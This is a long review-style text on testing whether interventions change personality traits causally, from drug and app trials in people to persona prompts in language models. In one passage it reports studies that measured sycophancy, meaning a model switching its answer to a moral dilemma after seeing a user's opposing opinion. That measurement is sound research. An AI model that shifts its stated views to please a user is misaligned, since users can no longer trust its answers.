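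When they made the reverse adjustment, controlling for the change in neuroticism, paroxetine no longer had a significant advantage over the placebo in relieving depression, which suggests that the drug may relieve depression partly by changing the trait. *Specific Pharmacological Effects of Paroxetine Comprise Psychological but Not Somatic Symptoms* found that paroxetine still reduced neuroticism more than the placebo did after adjustment for three measures of psychological symptoms, but that the reduction in neuroticism could not fully explain the drug's effect on two of those measures. Adjusting each variable for the other does not show which one changed first, or whether the drug changed both separately.

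Another way to rule out the influence of depression is to treat people who are not depressed. *Effect of Chronic Escitalopram versus Placebo on Personality Traits* tested a related drug in healthy people who had a parent, sibling or child with depression, and found no major direct effect on neuroticism. However, the participants' neuroticism was low to medium from the start, so it had less room to fall. Similarly, if a language model already scores near the top of an agreeableness scale, its score has less room to rise.

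Drugs also change several traits at once. In *Personality change in a trial of psilocybin therapy v. escitalopram treatment*, depressed patients on escitalopram became less neurotic, less disagreeable, less impulsive and more open over six weeks. Patients who received psilocybin therapy changed in the same four ways, and also became less introverted and more prone to absorption (becoming immersed in an experience). These are changes within each group over time, so recovery from depression may account for part of them. Even so, neither treatment could isolate the effects of neuroticism, because other traits changed with it.

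### People who want to change

Outside the clinic, most studies recruit people who want to change a trait and help them change it. *Changing personality traits with the help of a digital personality change intervention* (Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues, 2021) describes the largest trial of its time, which enrolled 1,523 people to use a smartphone app called PEACH for three months. Participants chose which of the Big Five to change and in which direction, and a chatbot gave them daily information, exercises and encouragement. A control group waited a month before starting.

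App users reported larger changes than people on the waiting list. Those who wanted to increase a trait rated themselves 0.52 standard deviations higher on it, and those who wanted to decrease one rated themselves 0.58 lower. Stieger and colleagues also asked friends, relatives and partners for ratings. These observers saw a change of 0.35 in people who wanted an increase, but no significant change (−0.22) in those who wanted a decrease. The changes were still present three months after the intervention ended.

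The observer ratings are fairly good evidence against the possibility that the app only changed how participants used the answer scale or read the items, since that would not have changed their friends' ratings. But participants recruited their own observers, mostly people very close to them, and a friend who had heard about the app might have looked for the change it was meant to produce. The waiting list also lasted only a month, so there was no untreated group to compare with the three-month changes. Olaru and colleagues add that only 36% of those who completed the first questionnaire also completed the final one, and that these people were more conscientious to begin with.

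Wanting to change a trait may itself help to change it. Hudson and Fraley, in *Volitional personality trait change*, ran two 16-week randomised experiments and found that people who wanted to increase a trait tended to report an increase, both on the questionnaire and in their daily behaviour. Of the two interventions meant to help them, one had no effect, and the other, which taught people to make specific if-then plans, sped up the change.

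A waiting list is supposed to control for the wish to change, since the people on it also signed up to change. *What explains personality change intervention effects?* (Krämer, Hopwood and colleagues, 2025) compared a programme of self-improvement with a programme of self-acceptance across three studies with 2,094 people. Both groups moved closer to the personality they wanted, but the apparent effect of the programmes disappeared when the researchers added a waiting list, because people on it moved about as far. The third study compared several kinds of control group. From it, the researchers concluded that their advertising might have attracted particular people and raised their expectations, which could have improved scores on neuroticism, conscientiousness and extraversion without any training.

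*Can personality be deliberately changed?* reports a larger, preregistered trial with 3,434 adults. Some participants spent eight weeks training a character strength of their choice, some did a placebo activity and some waited. Compared with the waiting list, the trained and placebo groups both gained in the chosen strength, extraversion and agreeableness, and became less neurotic, by similar amounts. People who knew the participants saw no difference between the groups in how much the strength had changed.

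Without the placebo group, this trial would have looked like a success, which shows why a comparison with no treatment at all is weak. A placebo for a language model might be a persona prompt that describes the character's home town and is as long and vivid as the prompt about being outgoing. If both prompts raised the extraversion score equally, the content about extraversion would not explain the increase.

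An intervention aimed at a different trait can serve the same purpose. In *Becoming more conscientious or more open to experience?*, Stieger, Wepfer and colleagues (2020) ran a two-week smartphone programme in which people chose to work on either self-discipline or openness to new activities. According to Olaru and colleagues, each group improved more on its chosen trait than on the other. A general urge to report improvement cannot explain this pattern, because it would have raised scores on both traits equally, but an urge to report improvement on the chosen trait could.

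### Acting extraverted

A much quicker experiment is to tell people how to behave. In the 2000s, William Fleeson, Murray McNiel and their colleagues instructed students to act extraverted or introverted during group discussions. Students reported better moods when they acted extraverted. In later randomised trials, participants followed the instruction for a week of everyday life. Mood again improved on average, though in one of these trials the more introverted participants benefited less and felt less authentic.

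This instruction is the closest human counterpart to a persona prompt, but the experiments answered a different question. The researchers manipulated extraversion and measured its effect on mood. When participants also rated how talkative or bold they had been, the ratings mainly confirmed that they had followed the instruction, and nobody concluded that a student's character had changed within one discussion.

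Psychologists distinguish traits from states, which are how a person feels, thinks or behaves at a particular time. In *Personality intervention affects emotional stability and extraversion*, Küchler, Borgdorf and colleagues (2025) measured states by asking people whether they had been stressed or relaxed during the past week, and traits by asking whether they were generally someone who handles stress well. This wording is less useful for separating the two in a language model under a persona prompt, because the model answers questions about what it is generally like while the prompt is still in force, like a person filling in a trait questionnaire while acting a part.

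The same intervention can also affect states and traits differently. In the trial with 3,434 adults, people who trained a character strength showed it more in their momentary states than people in the placebo group or people on the waiting list. The content of the training therefore affected states but made no detectable difference to trait ratings.

Küchler and colleagues looked for a link between changes in states and changes in traits. Their 165 participants, aged 19 to 78, attended eight weekly sessions, the first half mainly about coping with stress and the second half about dealing with other people. Besides questionnaires, they took an Implicit Association Test, a sorting task in which reaction times indicate how strongly a person associates themselves with words for a trait. This test is harder to fake than a questionnaire. Questionnaire scores rose for both emotional stability and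 extraversion, but the implicit measure changed only for extraversion. People whose weekly emotional stability improved more also gained more on the emotional stability questionnaire, but not on the implicit measure.

The two measures gave different results for emotional stability, so the questionnaire may have picked up a new self-image, a wish to report progress or a real change that reaction times did not capture. The analysis also cannot separate the effect of the intervention from the effect of time. The project had a randomised waiting list, but Küchler and colleagues left that comparison out because it covered only the weeks of the course and they were studying changes within each person over a longer period.

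### Whether the whole trait moved

A trait's average score can rise because one part of the trait rose a lot. Olaru and colleagues reanalysed the PEACH data to see whether this had happened. They studied 552 people who completed the questionnaire at both the beginning and the end, and concentrated on the three most popular goals. The questionnaire divides each trait into three narrower traits, called facets, with four items each. It calls neuroticism "negative emotionality". The table shows how much people's self-ratings had changed after three months, in standard deviations.

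| Goal (number of people) | Largest change | Middle | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| More extraverted (110) | Sociability +0.89 | Energy +0.20 | Assertiveness +0.12 |
| More conscientious (140) | Productiveness +0.64 | Organisation +0.42 | Responsibility −0.09 |
| Less negative emotionality (168) | Anxiety −0.57 | Emotional volatility −0.36 | Depression −0.22 |

Olaru and colleagues tested for a single cause by fitting a factor model in which the facet averages could change only if the trait changed, and therefore only in proportion to their loadings. They then measured how much this restriction lowered the comparative fit index. They counted a drop of more than 0.002 as a violation, because in simulations this threshold caught 73% of true departures and gave a false alarm in 3% of the cases without one. The restriction failed for extraversion (a drop of 0.018), conscientiousness (0.013)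 and, narrowly, negative emotionality (0.003).

Some of the facets failed as well. In the extraversion group, agreement with "Has an assertive personality" rose by 0.37 points on the five-point scale, while the other three assertiveness items did not change. People who wanted less negative emotionality had lower depression scores because they reported more optimism after setbacks and more comfort with themselves. They did not report feeling sad less often, although someone reading only the facet score would have concluded that they had become less depressed.

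Friends and relatives reported no significant change in the extraversion group's sociability, which had risen most in the participants' own ratings. By the follow-up, however, they rated the group 0.40 standard deviations higher on assertiveness. Olaru and colleagues suggest that participants may have been more sociable mainly with new acquaintances, who did not provide ratings.

The uneven changes do not seem to be only an artefact of who chose each goal. People who sign up because they feel unusually unsociable will tend to score closer to average the next time, even if nothing has happened to them. This could have contributed to the extraversion group's results, since that group began much further below the other participants on sociability (1.11 standard deviations) than on assertiveness or energy (0.40 each). But the conscientiousness group began about equally low on productiveness and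 responsibility, and only productiveness rose. In the original trial, people on the waiting list also did not move towards their goals.

A simpler explanation is that people worked on whatever they cared about. Most of those who chose extraversion were men, and most were single, so they may have been more interested in getting to know people than in leading meetings. In that case, the app changed several narrow habits. The result counts against the claim that the app raised extraversion as a whole, but extraversion could still cause people's answers even if this app didn't change it.

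The comparison groups consisted of people working on other traits, yet seven of the nine facets failed the test over time in these groups, as did conscientiousness as a whole. Using the app apparently changed some parts of traits that nobody in these groups had chosen to work on. For instance, people became more comfortable with themselves whatever their goal.

### Schooling and general intelligence

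Researchers have asked the same question about general intelligence, or g. Many psychologists use this latent variable to explain why people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Schooling raises test scores. When Norway extended compulsory education from seven years to nine, different areas adopted the reform at different times, essentially at random. Among more than 100,000 men, each extra year of schooling added about 3.7 IQ points. The extra years might have raised g or taught particular skills that the tests happen to use.

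Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, compared these possibilities in 1,091 people born in 1936. Most had taken an intelligence test at age 11, and at about 70 they took ten tests of memory, reasoning, speed and other abilities. Ritchie and colleagues fitted three models to the data, all of which took account of the score at age 11:

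- In model A, years of schooling affected the ten tests only through g.
- In model B, schooling affected g and also had direct effects on two of the tests.
- In model C, schooling had direct effects on seven tests and no effect on g.

All three models fitted well by the usual standards, with comparative fit indices of 0.961, 0.963 and 0.966. Anyone who had fitted only model A would have found a significant path from schooling to g and no obvious reason to doubt it. But model A had the worst score of the three on the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters and on which lower is better. Model C scored 9.9 below B and 19.1 below A. Model C still came first when Ritchie and colleagues changed which extra correlations the models allowed. When they adjusted all the later tests separately for the score at age 11, its lead over model B shrank to 1.8.

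Model A loses because the effects of schooling are not proportional to the loadings. Choosing between B and C is harder. Let β be the effect of schooling on g, and δᵢ its direct effect on test i. The total effect on that test is then

λᵢβ + δᵢ

Ten tests give ten total effects, but there are eleven unknowns: β and the ten direct effects, the δs. Any value of β therefore fits if the direct effects can vary freely to compensate. Model C sets β to zero. The best argument for this is that the three tests without a direct path depend on g, yet showed no clear effect of schooling after adjustment for childhood ability. If schooling had raised g, its direct effects on exactly these three tests would have had to cancel the increase.

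The study was also observational, and almost sixty years separated the two rounds of testing. Ritchie and colleagues acknowledge that schooling might have raised g earlier in life, with the effect fading by old age. The childhood measure was a single test, so the models could not estimate how g had changed.

Training experiments have produced a similar result. Olaru and colleagues describe a study in which people improved on tests of abstract, verbal and spatial reasoning after practising cognitive tasks, but a single general factor could not account for the gains.

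According to *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span*, the evidence counts against an effect of schooling on g if g causes the separate abilities. But on the mutualism model, which resembles the network account of personality, the abilities are correlated because they strengthen one another, and g only summarises them. Schooling could then act only on particular abilities, so its failure to act through g would be expected.

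### When the instructions bias the test

The wording around a test can lower scores without lowering the ability the test measures. Stereotype threat is the hypothesis that people perform worse when they fear confirming a negative belief about their group. Wicherts, Dolan and Hessen (2005), in *Stereotype Threat and Group Differences in Test Performance*, pointed out that such an effect would be measurement bias, because two people with the same ability would get different scores if only one of them felt threatened.

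Wicherts and colleagues analysed three experiments and found that stereotype threat biased the tests. In the first, according to an outside summary, white and minority pupils at Dutch high schools took a test with several parts. Some heard only that it concerned their interests and abilities, while others also heard that it was an intelligence test. Wicherts and colleagues compared the factor models between conditions, as Olaru and colleagues later did between points in time. If the description had lowered only ability, one set of loadings and intercepts would have fitted every group.

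Average scores alone would have shown only that the pupils did worse. The factor models indicated that part of this effect did not come from a change in the ability. A researcher can do the same analysis when a language model answers a questionnaire under two different introductions.

### Twins and genes

Twin studies are also something like an experiment on personality. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share half on average, so researchers can compare how similar the two kinds of twins are to estimate how much of the variation in a trait, or of the covariance between two items, comes from genes and how much from the environment. A twin study does not change anyone's extraversion, but it has the advantage that participants' guesses about what the researcher hopes to find cannot affect their genes. Those guesses could still affect their answers.

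If extraversion is the common cause of its items, genes and environment can make two items correlate only by affecting extraversion. If genes then account for 40% of the variation in extraversion, they must also account for 40% of the covariance between every pair of items. Geneticists call this the common pathway model. In the alternative, the independent pathway model, genes and environment act on the items directly, so their shares of the covariance may differ from one pair to another.

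In *Can genetics help psychometrics?* (2013), Franić and colleagues explain why this matters for deciding how many factors a questionnaire measures. Genes might link the items in one pattern and the environment in another. Ordinary correlations between the items mix the two patterns, so a factor analysis of them may not give a clear answer. They illustrate the problem with simulations and with data on anxiety, depression and related problems in children.

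Franić (2014) later asked whether the Big Five are psychological entities or statistical constructs by applying the same comparison to individual questionnaire items. The genetic and environmental influences each showed five factors, but they did not have the proportions that the common pathway model requires. Briley and Tucker-Drob (2012) had already found a related result with facets. For three of the Big Five, models in which all the shared influences acted through the broad trait fitted worse than models in which they acted on the facets directly.

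These findings weaken the assumption that each broad trait is a single cause, even in people. Personality questionnaires may still measure real causes, but ones narrower than the Big Five. The findings also make human loadings a doubtful standard for language models. If genes and experience do not change people's answers in proportion to the loadings, it would be unsurprising if a persona prompt also failed to do so in a model.

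More recent work uses individual genetic variants instead of twins. As *Beyond the factor indeterminacy problem using genome-wide association data* explains, many causal models can account for the same correlations among measured variables, and associations with particular variants can help researchers choose between them. Each variant can serve as the Z in the proportionality test, so researchers can repeat the test with many variants, which comes close to the variety of interventions that VanderWeele and Vansteelandt recommend.

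### The same designs with a language model

Experiments on a language model avoid several problems that complicate the human trials. The experimenter can run identical copies with and without the intervention, so the groups do not differ at the start, and there are no participants who drop out or choose a trait because they feel they lack it. Each copy can also answer every item in a fresh context, whereas participants in the PEACH trial answered the same questionnaire three times and may have remembered their earlier answers.

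Two copies of one model are still only one respondent. Running each copy ten thousand times shows very precisely how that model reacts, but not whether other models react the same way. This also makes effect sizes hard to compare with those from studies of people. The 0.52 in the PEACH trial is a change expressed as a fraction of the spread between people. If a researcher divides a model's change by the spread between repeated runs, which may be tiny, even a trivial change can produce an enormous d. Researchers can avoid this by reporting the change in scale points or relative to the spread between different models.

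For language models, the informant can be a person or another model that reads what the altered model writes in ordinary tasks and rates how outgoing it seems, without knowing which intervention it received. Such a rater can be more independent than the friends in the PEACH trial, who knew the participants well and may have known which traits they were trying to change. Blinding can still fail if the model's writing mentions its instructions or repeatedly describes the model as outgoing. As with the human observers, disagreements between the ratings and the questionnaire may be the most informative results. For example, a model's questionnaire answers may describe a love of company while its writing in conversation stays the same.

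If an intervention changes a person's answers and follow-up shows that the change has lasted for months, it is unlikely to be only a passing mood. But a change to a model's weights lasts until someone changes them again, so repeating the questionnaire three months later would show nothing new. A harder test would be to train the model further on unrelated material, or to question it after a long conversation about something else, and check whether the whole pattern of answers persists.

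## Prompting a model to take on a trait

Adding a few adjectives to a prompt can greatly change a language model's personality scores. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) used such prompts to move one model's extraversion score from almost the lowest possible value to almost the highest. It is much less clear whether the prompts also changed anything in the model that deserves to be called extraversion.

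### Building a persona

Serapio-García and colleagues started with pairs of adjectives for the two ends of each Big Five trait, such as "silent" and "talkative" for extraversion. They took most of the pairs from a list by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg. A psychometrician wrote more to cover things their questionnaire measures that the list missed, bringing the total to 104 pairs. They then added adverbs to create nine levels, from "extremely silent" through "a bit silent", "neither silent nor talkative" and "a bit talkative" to "extremely talkative".

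Each prompt combined the adjectives for one trait at one level with a short life description, such as that of someone who gardens and bakes pies. The 50 descriptions were meant to make the answers vary as they would in a sample of people. Five traits, nine levels and 50 descriptions make 2,250 prompts. The model rated all 300 statements of the IPIP-NEO, a long Big Five questionnaire, under each prompt.

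Each call contained only one statement, along with the persona and the rating scale, so the model could not use its earlier answers to keep later ones consistent. Many studies instead present the whole questionnaire at once. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), for example, mainly used a single call for 68 items. When Sühr and colleagues tried both methods with the same personas, Llama 2's answers had higher loadings if the earlier answers stayed visible.

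The researchers chose the adjectives to cover what the questionnaire measures, so the prompts fail Woodward's third requirement for an informative intervention.

### Nine levels of extraversion

Serapio-García and colleagues tested twelve models. The newest, GPT-4o, dates from 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced all of them. For each trait, they calculated the rank correlation between the instructed level and the measured score, which is 1 if a higher instructed level always goes with a higher score. The average correlation over the five traits was at least 0.80 in eleven of the twelve models. The table shows some of the results for extraversion, on a scale from 1 to 5.

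| Model | Rank correlation | Median score at lowest level | Median score at highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.98 | 1.02 | 4.90 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.97 | 1.07 | 4.98 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.95 | 1.07 | 4.72 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.85 | 1.32 | 3.87 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.80 | 2.32 | 3.10 |

The correlation reflects only the order of the scores. Mistral's correlation is 0.80 even though its score moved by less than one point. A model whose score barely changed with the adverbs, except for a jump from 1.1 to 4.8 in the middle of the range, could also have a correlation near 1. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) still describes prompt-based control of trait intensity as poorly understood.

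A general tendency to agree cannot explain the extreme scores, because the questionnaire contains many reverse-keyed items. But the extreme scores cannot be used for the proportionality test, because nearly every item moved by almost four points, whatever its loading. Extraversion has 60 items, so an average of 1.02 means that GPT-4o gave the lowest-scoring answer to all but about one of them. At the highest level, its ratings totaled only six points less than the maximum of 300. Comparing "a bit silent" with "a bit talkative" would let the items move by different amounts.

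Serapio-García and colleagues report these results for whole scales and do not compare how far each item moved with its loading. They ran a cautious factor analysis on separate data, which came from prompts with life descriptions but no trait adjectives. Over 72% of the items loaded on the expected factor for GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B, but under 45% did for Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mixtral. Loadings like these, combined with small changes in the instructed level, could reasonably support a proportionality test on the better models.

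Traits that the prompt did not target stayed fairly stable. In a 62-billion-parameter version of Flan-PaLM, the median openness score remained near 3 when prompts targeted other traits, while conscientiousness and neuroticism fluctuated more. Prompts that set all five traits to extremes at once were less effective. The gap in scores between "extremely low" and "extremely high" prompts, averaged over the traits, fell from 3.5 to 2.5 points in GPT-4o and from 3.1 to 1.3 in Llama 2-Chat 70B.

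Serapio-García and colleagues suggest that smaller models lack the capacity to follow so many instructions. The adjectives may also have conflicted. Their list has "cheerful" under extraversion and "depressed" under neuroticism, so a character who is extremely high on both is nearly contradictory.

### What the personas write and do

To check whether the personas affected more than questionnaires, Serapio-García and colleagues had four of the models write social media updates under the same 2,250 descriptions. A program trained on people's real updates then estimated the writer's personality. These estimates closely followed the instructed levels, with average rank correlations from 0.68 to 0.82 across models. Their correlation with the questionnaire scores averaged 0.67, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people.

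This is good evidence that the instruction affects writing as well as ratings, but weaker evidence that the questionnaire measures a trait that shapes the writing. The prompt required every update to reflect the person's character. Both tasks also used the same adjectives, so the scores would correlate even if the adjectives affected each task separately. The comparison with people also favors the models, because personas that range from "extremely low" to "extremely high" differ much more than ordinary people do, which raises correlations.

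*Stories of Your Life as Others* (2026) also gave models characters to express, but in longer texts. Ten models wrote life stories based on the psychometric profiles of real people. After biographical identifiers were removed, other models matched the stories to the profiles with 79% accuracy.

A harder test is a task that doesn't ask for self-expression. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave two personas to 12 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3 235B. One persona was agreeable and the other high in self-regulation, the ability to control one's behaviour in pursuit of goals. Besides questionnaires, the models did one task per persona:

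- For the agreeable persona, the task measured sycophancy. The model answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion, and the researchers recorded whether it switched.
- For the self-regulated persona, the task measured risk-taking. The model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earned points and bad ones lost them.

People who are more agreeable tend to be more sycophantic, and people with more self-regulation tend to take fewer risks. Han and colleagues tested whether scores on these traits and behaviors could predict which persona a model had been prompted to adopt. They used logistic regression, where a coefficient of β means that a score one standard deviation higher multiplies the odds that the persona was present by e^β. Across three ways of writing the prompt, the coefficient was 3.6 to 4.4 for self-reported agreeableness and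 2.2 to 2.9 for self-reported self-regulation. It was −0.05 to 0.32 for sycophancy and −0.14 to 0.20 for risk-taking. So an increase of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds by at least 37, while the same increase in sycophancy multiplied them by at most 1.4. None of the risk-taking coefficients was statistically significant.

Han and colleagues conclude that personas change how models describe themselves without consistently changing what they do. But the contrast is less stark than the coefficients make it seem, because even in people, traits predict single behaviours weakly, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. If the persona had raised agreeableness by two standard deviations, and agreeableness affected sycophancy with a correlation of 0.20, sycophancy would have risen by 0.4 standard deviations, for a coefficient of about 0.4. The largest observed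 coefficient, 0.32, is not far below that. The other sycophancy results and the risk-taking results are harder to reconcile with a large change in the trait.

Han and colleagues entered six questionnaire scores into the regression together, so each self-report coefficient measures what that score adds once the other five are known. With the self-regulation persona, conscientiousness had a larger coefficient (4.2 to 4.8) than self-regulation, and agreeableness had a negative one. Han and colleagues interpret the negative coefficient as a fall in agreeableness, but it could also appear if agreeableness rose less than the other scores would predict.

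In a follow-up, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), much the same team gave 11 models a questionnaire about their behaviour in each task, such as how carefully they intended to play the card game. Within one conversation, these answers correlated with risk-taking at 0.22, sycophancy at 0.47 and honesty at 0.67. The strongest Big Five correlations were 0.06 to 0.07. When the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations, the correlation with sycophancy collapsed. Persona prompts made the self-reports more stable across conversations but did not make behaviour match them.

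Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that answers and behaviour might agree either because a stable state of the model affects both or because the model acts on answers still in its context. *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?* (2025) gives an example of answers shaping behaviour. Personas alone made little difference to the players' strategies, but the strategies matched the personas much better when the researchers used a personality questionnaire to translate each persona into strategic choices.

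Some personas do change behaviour. In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026), Sakai and colleagues found that agreeable personas led GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray. "Cooperative" is one of the standard adjectives for agreeableness, so describing an agreeable person comes close to telling the model to cooperate.

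Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, found that this kind of match matters a lot. They built three investigation games with the same structure and four types of action (reading, talking, testing and moving) but different stories: a disease outbreak, a computer fault and a jewel theft. Three models played the games with ten personas, for 1,890 sessions. The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in reading, talking and testing as the persona did.

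Within a single game, personas could still make a large difference. But a program trained to recognise the ten personas in one game identified them in another only 10.4% of the time, when guessing would give 10%. The personas that remained recognisable were described in terms that pointed to an available action. For example, a character who "prefers learning through conversation" talked more in every game, while a "big-picture" thinker behaved differently in each. When Wang and colleagues rewrote one of the most consistent personas in abstract terms but kept its psychological content, its consistency across games fell by 95%.

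### Stories that induce a state

A prompt can also change a model's answers without describing any trait. In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025) gave a late-2023 version of GPT-4 an inventory of 20 statements about present feelings, such as "I am tense". Before each statement, they placed a first-person account of about 300 words describing an accident, an ambush, a disaster, an assault or a military trauma. Total scores on the inventory range from 20 to 80, and 45 or more counts as high anxiety in people.

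The average score was 30.8 without a story and 67.8 after a traumatic one. The accident had the smallest effect (61.6) and the military story the largest (77.2). When the model then read a relaxation exercise, the average fell to 44.4. A neutral text raised the score less than any of the traumatic stories, so the extra text alone does not explain the effect. A tendency to agree does not explain it either, because half of the statements describe calm and a model that fully agreed with everything would score only 50.

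This experiment avoids the most obvious overlap between the instructions and the questionnaire items, because nobody told GPT-4 to be anxious. But the model may have answered as the narrator of the text it was given. Someone who had just described being ambushed would be expected to report anxiety, and to report less of it after a relaxation exercise. Ben-Zion and colleagues call the anxiety metaphorical.

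A story in which the narrator stays calm through a terrible event would help here. If the score did not rise, matching the narrator's calm, the model would probably be answering in character. If it rose anyway, the distressing content would have some effect of its own.

Instructions that do name the state also affect writing. In *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, GPT-4 wrote many more negative messages when told to mimic an anxious state than when told to mimic a non-anxious one (d = 1.58). Ben-Zion and colleagues did not test whether their stories changed anything besides answers to the inventory.

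### Effects on individual questions

A few studies from 2026 examine answers to individual questions rather than scale scores. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) gave two small models questions from the World Values Survey, with and without a demographic description of the respondent. Most answers hardly changed, but a minority changed considerably, which an average would have hidden. However, the survey covers many subjects, so there was no reason to expect a single cause to change every answer.

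Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, come closer to a proportionality test. In seven small open models, they varied 57 attributes, such as tolerance for risk, one at a time and recorded how the log-odds of each answer changed on 226 two-choice questions. They did this before and after the training that makes a model follow instructions, then tested whether the effects after training equaled the earlier effects times a constant. This test has the same form as VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's test without loadings.

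A single multiplier accounted for 64% to 79% of the squared size of the effects, depending on the model. Allowing different multipliers for different attributes and types of question improved predictions for new questions by at most about three percentage points. So the profile of effects mostly kept its shape after training, though with substantial exceptions. This is not strong evidence for traits, because the prompts were the same before and after training, and a model that matched words in the prompt to words in the questions could also produce a similar profile both times.

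When Zhou and colleagues reworded the prompts, multipliers learned from the old wording predicted the effects worse than newly fitted ones in all six models they tested. Some of this is compatible with traits causing the answers, since a new phrase might convey one attribute more strongly than another. But results obtained with one phrasing may not hold for another. Neither study compared the items of a single trait scale with their loadings.

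### Playing a part and having a trait

A score that rises steadily over nine levels, across hundreds of statements answered separately, is unlikely to be an accident. The model must have learned how the statements relate to the adjectives, well enough to distinguish "a bit" from "very". But a good novelist has the same knowledge, and could answer the questionnaire as a shy character and then as a sociable one without becoming more outgoing. Serapio-García described the results similarly in an announcement by St John's College, Cambridge, saying that models can reliably change how they "mimic" personality.

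The correlations among the answers could also arise without a trait, because the persona text is present in every call and could itself be their common cause. To defend the trait interpretation, researchers have to show that the text first changes one thing in the model, which then changes the answers.

Those who see role-play as a rival explanation doubt that the model has a trait for the prompt to change. They would say that a model given a persona prompt has only the description and its general knowledge of people to work from. Han and colleagues similarly attribute the self-reports to surface-level pattern matching. If a trait had really changed, the model's behaviour in the moral dilemmas and the card game should have changed too.

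The opposing view is that a model playing a part can have the trait for the length of the conversation. A novelist has a personality separate from her characters', but a language model may not have one separate from its persona. Its usual helpful manner is also learned, and may be just another part. If so, the model has no truer level of extraversion beneath the persona.

This view also fits Gordon Allport's 1937 definition of a trait, which *From Representations to Behaviors* (Zhang, Wang and Su, 2026) draws on. Allport argued that a trait leads a person to respond to different situations in ways that look different but serve the same function. An agreeable person, for example, might comfort someone in one situation and propose a compromise in another. A persona that responded this way throughout a conversation would have much of what Allport meant by a trait, though not the stability over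 time that psychologists usually require.

*The Ethics Engine* (2025) argues that researchers can measure a model's traits even though its answers are sensitive to prompts, because they can vary the persona and look for what stays the same. That may work for a model's underlying leanings, but it does not help to interpret a trait that a prompt has induced, because that trait changes with the persona.

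The disagreement is partly about how long something must last to count as a trait and partly empirical. A persona prompt might put the model into a single state that affects all its ratings and its behaviour in situations the prompt does not mention. That state would be a common cause of the answers, whether or not one calls it role-play. Alternatively, the model might work out each answer separately by comparing the question with the adjectives in the prompt, in which case role-play would be a rival explanation. A skilled model would give much the same questionnaire answers either way, so behaviour that the adjectives do not suggest is better evidence of which is happening.

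So far, this evidence mostly favours the sceptics. The personas in Wang and colleagues' games rarely behaved in recognisably similar ways when the story changed, unless their descriptions specified an action. Those experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may play a character more consistently across stories.

Another useful experiment would be to prompt a model to play someone with a mistaken self-image, such as a man who considers himself the life of the party but avoids conversation and always leaves early. A capable model would probably give him a high extraversion score but have him behave like an introvert. His score would then depend on the model's prediction of how he would describe himself, rather than on how extraverted he is. People who lack self-knowledge can show the same mismatch, so this result would not prove that models have no traits. But it would show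 that a persona's questionnaire score and behaviour can have different causes even when the model plays the part perfectly.

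## Wording shared by the instruction and the questionnaire

A model that has just read "you are talkative" will probably agree more strongly with "I talk a lot". The two phrases mean nearly the same thing, so a program trained to continue text coherently can agree with the second because it has read the first, without having the trait. This lexical-overlap explanation applies whenever the material that induces a trait shares words or near-synonyms with the items that measure it. Serapio-García and colleagues chose adjectives to cover the content of their questionnaire, which made overlap almost certain.

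### What similarity predicts and what loadings predict

Let sᵢ stand for the similarity in meaning between the prompt and item i. It is 1 for the same meaning, 0 for an unrelated sentence and −1 for a contradiction. If only the wording matters, the effect on each item is

Δᵢ = γsᵢ

where γ is how strongly the model responds to similar wording. If only the trait matters, the effect is λᵢΔη, as before. The two explanations differ over items that have a high value on one measure and a low value on the other. "I talk to myself when I am alone" resembles the prompt but has little to do with extraversion, so only overlap would move it much. "I feel at ease in a room full of strangers" shares no words with the prompt, but a more extraverted model should agree with it more.

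Most questionnaires contain few items like these. Test developers tend to drop items with low loadings, and the items they keep often name the trait directly. A researcher who wants a strong prompt also chooses direct words, often the same ones. If similarity were exactly proportional to the loadings, so that sᵢ = cλᵢ, the wording effect would be γcλᵢ and would pass the proportionality test. The researcher would then report γc as the change in extraversion.

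The match is usually imperfect, so a regression can in principle separate the effects of similarity and loading. But if the two variables correlate at 0.9 across items, the standard errors of both estimates are about 2.3 times as large as with no correlation. Asking each question another thousand times would help very little, because most of the uncertainty comes from having too few items and too little variety among them.

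### How well wording predicts people's answers

The suspicion that wording produces questionnaire results predates today's language models. *Predicting Survey Responses* (Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues, 2014) set out a semantic theory of survey response, which holds that answers correlate largely because the items overlap in meaning. Someone who rates "Today is Monday" as very true will probably rate "Tomorrow is Tuesday" the same way, and explaining this doesn't require a latent variable.

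Arnulf and colleagues tested the theory with text algorithms that had no access to anyone's answers. One learned the meanings of words from newspapers, business magazines and press releases, and another relied on a database of word relations compiled by linguists. The algorithms scored the similarity of every pair of items in several surveys about leadership and motivation at work. The researchers then compared these scores with the correlations among real employees' answers, and report that the algorithms explained 60–86% of the variance.

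That figure refers to variance in the correlations between items. The theory doesn't predict whether a particular person likes their boss. The figure also depends on what counts as wording. In the three workplace samples, similarity alone explained 79%, 53% and 47% of the variance. Adding information about which scale each item belonged to raised this to 86%, 68% and 87%. Because the algorithms could hardly distinguish "It is raining" from "It is not raining", the researchers used leadership theory to decide which similarities should count as negative.

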